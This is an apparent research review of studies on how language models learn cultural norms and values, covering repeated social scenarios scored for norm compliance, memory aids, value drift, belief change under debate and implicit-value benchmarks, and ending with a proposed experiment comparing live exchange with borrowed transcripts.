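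In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen studied models taking part in exchanges that have consequences. They built 1,264 scenarios: 359 for Japan, 333 for New Zealand, 242 for Saudi Arabia, 216 for France and 114 for China. In each scenario, the model under test (the learner) talks to a partner played by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. The partner has a name, a background, a culture and a short list of norms taken from existing collections. The learner has a goal but no persona or list of norms.

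In one scenario, the learner wants a long-term freight contract from Stacey Wilson, a 41-year-old logistics director in New Zealand. Stacey is easygoing and jokes a lot, but her norms are plain speaking about business, common sense, and no renegotiating once both sides have agreed. If the learner takes her tone as permission to be vague, she turns the learner down. Her instructions forbid her to explain why.

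The conversation lasts at most four turns. Gemma 4 31B then acts as judge and gives the learner a reputation score: 1 if it showed every norm on the list, 0 if it showed only some, and −1 if it violated any. Winning the contract doesn't affect the score.

The researchers compared three aids on six small models, each of which played 50 scenarios per culture three times. With situational reasoning, the learner writes a one-sentence thought about its goal and the likely norms before each reply. With turn-by-turn memory, it records what the partner seems to believe and want during the conversation. With reflective memory, it reviews the whole transcript and the change in its reputation afterwards, then writes down general norms. Both kinds of memory add notes from the two most similar past conversations to the learner's prompt, one of which is always an earlier attempt at the same scenario.

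| Learner | No aid | Reasoning | Turn-by-turn memory | Reflective memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Reflective memory raised all six models' scores by 0.10 to 0.22, and every gain was statistically significant. A gain of 0.20 is equivalent to turning a violation into full compliance in one conversation out of ten. Reasoning produced a significant gain only for Qwen3 8B, and turn-by-turn memory made both Llama models worse. Most of the improvement from reflective memory came by the second attempt. In a longer run, Gemma 4 E4B's score rose from 0.21 on its first attempt to 0.35 on its fifth.

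Some of the gain on repeated scenarios comes from having played them before. On new scenarios, the notes raised the score of Gemma 4 E4B by 0.12 and that of Qwen3 8B by 0.06, roughly a half and a third of their gains on repeated ones. The researchers report no test with notes from the wrong culture, so part of the gain on new scenarios could come from ordinary tact rather than cultural knowledge. For example, one note for Japan is to respect the host's pace before starting a discussion, which would rarely be a mistake in France either.

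A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the learner got its information from the exchange. The researchers rewrote 15 norms to contradict expectations, for example by requiring respect for children instead of seniors. They called every partner "Agent 12345" and listed its culture as unknown. The learner couldn't have derived these norms from knowledge of real countries. Reflective memory raised the score of Gemma 4 E4B from −0.42 to −0.03. But 15 scenarios is very few, and the improvement from one attempt to the next was not statistically significant.

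The scores are reasonably sound. Human evaluators accepted 92% of the judge's decisions in a sample of 60. In about 8% of a sample of 60 successful conversations, the partner revealed a norm despite its instructions.

### Norms of conduct, kept in notes

These models learned how to behave, but nobody asked them the World Values Survey questions before and after, so the experiment can't show whether their expressed values changed. A model might learn to wait politely for a Japanese host to open the discussion and still rate obedience as unimportant in children.

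The learning also lasted only as long as the notes, because the researchers did not change the model's weights. They avoided further training partly because it can damage what a model already knows. One way to test for a more lasting effect would be to have the learner write replies with the notes in its prompt, then train it on those replies without the notes. Wang and colleagues did something similar with stated norms.

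Accurate notes weren't enough either. Outside the Llama family, smaller and larger models wrote notes about equally close to the true norms, but the larger models usually behaved better. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen call this an "inference-execution gap".

### Whether conversation moves values

Values may be harder to shift than manners. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave 1,238 agents the profiles of World Values Survey respondents. Each agent then had about six conversations on subjects such as remote work and the retirement age. After each conversation, the agent's memory stored a summary of its stance and of any effect on its values. A separate model rated the values each agent expressed.

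Only 1.9% to 6.4% of agents drifted from the values they first expressed, even by the stricter of two criteria. Gemma 4 E4B, the model that did best with Stacey and the other partners, had the highest rate. The measure probably understates the change, because it compares an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. Also, more than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values at the start, so many of those that didn't drift were keeping values they hadn't been assigned.

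The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that conduct is easier to learn than values. Atif and colleagues told each agent to represent a particular person, and no agent was denied a contract because of its opinions.

Argument can move a model's opinions much further, at least for a while. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate another model or read long political texts. GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of questions after ten rounds of debate, compared with 13.5% after reading. The other three models that did both also changed more after debate. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, changed its position on 44.4% of questions after debate and 12.2% after reading.

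This isn't a direct comparison of taking part with reading, because the debates were about moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the reading was followed by questions on politics, such as gun control. The debates also had an opponent trying to persuade the model. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately, with the debate or the text still in the model's context, so they don't know whether any of the changes would last.

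### What a model can get from a transcript

A model that only reads has to pick up values that the speakers never state. Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* with CQ-Bench, a set of stories in which several characters chat in places like a school or a restaurant. GPT-4o-mini wrote each story around five attitudes to survey statements, such as agreeing that work is a duty towards society, and then rewrote lines that gave an attitude away.

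In one task, a model has to pick the story's attitudes from a list of 15. Guessing would score about 0.33. Three people averaged 0.77, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.81. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.42, and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.27. These models are old now, but the main study usually uses Llama 3.1 8B as its student.

If that student misses most unstated values, this may explain why the social conversations lowered its KL divergence by only 0.031 on their own but by 0.090 with the intent notes, which state some of what the student would otherwise have to infer. The argument is inconclusive, though, because training on polite refusals could make a model more deferential even if it can't name deference as the value behind them. A model can also identify that a character sees work as a duty without giving that answer itself.

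Small models can learn the skill from only 500 examples of another model's reasoning. When Liu, Dey and colleagues trained four small models this way, overall performance improved by more than 10%, although results on ethical values fell slightly.

Models can also learn from transcripts in which someone else's mistakes are corrected. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (Yu, Kaushik and Thompson, 2026), models were trained on written records of routes through a grid with some penalized squares, without taking part in any exchange. In one dataset, an expert avoided these squares. In the other, a novice ignored the penalties, and an expert took over after the novice had spent two moves in a row on penalized squares. When a test started on a penalized square, models trained on the expert alone could not produce a valid route, while those trained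 on the corrections often could.

Models trained on the corrections also entered penalty squares, because nothing in the data marked the novice's moves as bad. Labels for "novice" and "expert" helped a great deal. When only 0.5% of the routes came from an expert acting alone, models with labels found the best route 30% of the time, while models without them almost never found it.

CLCA's conversations probably contain few corrections of this kind, because the teacher plays both characters as people from the same country. A transcript in which a foreign visitor is vague with Stacey and loses the contract would contain one. If social conversations teach values partly through mistakes and the reactions to them, CLCA may have left out some of the most useful material. The model could read such transcripts without taking part in the conversations.

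### Adjusting to a partner

Taking part lets a model adapt to the person in front of it, which a fixed transcript can't offer. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, had models revise their picture of a partner after every message. The model compares the message with several national profiles, each made up of Hofstede's six dimensions, and gives each profile a weight:

qᵢ = πᵢℓᵢ / Σⱼ πⱼℓⱼ

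Here πᵢ is the model's estimate of how likely the partner is to come from culture i, given the conversation so far, and ℓᵢ is how well the new message fits that culture. The model then mixes the weighted profiles with the style it observes directly and plans its reply.

This method raised the overall score of Qwen2.5 7B on SOTOPIA, a test of social skill, from 3.56 to 3.80. Without the cultural profiles, the score was 3.61. But the method doesn't change the model's weights, and the score covers things like reaching goals and maintaining relationships. The result shows the model accommodating a partner's culture, but is no evidence that it has taken on the partner's values.

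Liu, Reichart and Korhonen adapted their turn-by-turn memory from this work, keeping the record of the partner's beliefs and desires. This memory was less reliable than notes written after the conversation, perhaps because a single message is weak evidence of a norm.

### A matched comparison

*INTERACT* (Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues, 2024) partly compares reading with taking part, but only for learning facts, in this case about new songs, films, news and research. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of quiz questions correctly with no help, 60% after five rounds of questioning a teacher model, and 71% after reading a prepared lesson instead. Asking questions after the lesson raised its score to 72%. Taking part therefore helped but wasn't necessary, and the model learned more from a good text than from a short conversation. Kendapadi and colleagues also ask whether borrowed dialogues can replace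 a student's own questioning, and researchers could test the same thing for culture.

Such a test must take into account that a language model keeps only the text of a conversation. In reflective memory, the model writes its notes from a finished transcript and a score. A second copy of the model that had never spoken to Stacey would write much the same notes from the same transcript and score. Likewise, two copies fine-tuned on one transcript with the same settings and seed end up with the same weights, regardless of which one took part in the conversation.

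Participation can therefore matter in only two ways. The transcript contains the learner's own mistakes and the partner's reaction to them, and later conversations depend on what the learner has picked up. To test whether either helps, the researchers would need to compare a learner's own conversations with someone else's.

| Arm | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Expert transcripts | Two people from the culture deal with each other, as in CLCA |
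| Borrowed transcripts | A different model talks to the partner, makes mistakes and meets the partner's reactions |
| Live exchange | The learner talks to the partner itself |

The borrowed and live arms would each need one version with reputation scores and one without. Otherwise, better results in the live arm might come from the score, which is feedback on the learner's performance, rather than from the exchange itself. All arms should use the same scenarios, about the same number of words, the same procedure for updating memory or weights, and several random seeds. The borrowed transcripts should come from another model family, because a copy of the learner would make nearly the same mistakes. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen ran conversations with six learners, so they could start by giving Llama 3.1 8B the transcripts of Gemma 4 E4B's conversations.

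The tests should include unseen scenarios from the right country and a wrong one, and the 44 survey questions asked without a persona. Learners with memory would answer once with their notes and once without. Another version could update the weights through live exchange, as in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), which sets up fine-tuning as an exchange between a student model and a teacher.

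If transcripts of exchanges the model took no part in worked as well as live exchange, the model would not need to take part, though it might still need to see people get things wrong. If live exchange worked better, CLCA's result would probably understate what social interaction can do. Either way, the partner would still be a language model following a list of norms. Liu and colleagues suggest using conversations with real people from the target cultures, and say their effect is unknown.

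None of these arms involves collaborative learning, which Liu and colleagues left out of CLCA because it creates new culture instead of passing on an existing one. Stacey's norms are also fixed, so only the learner adjusts. To study collaboration, researchers would need a partner whose norms can change as well. They would also need a different measure of success, since no survey data exist for a culture that two models have just invented.
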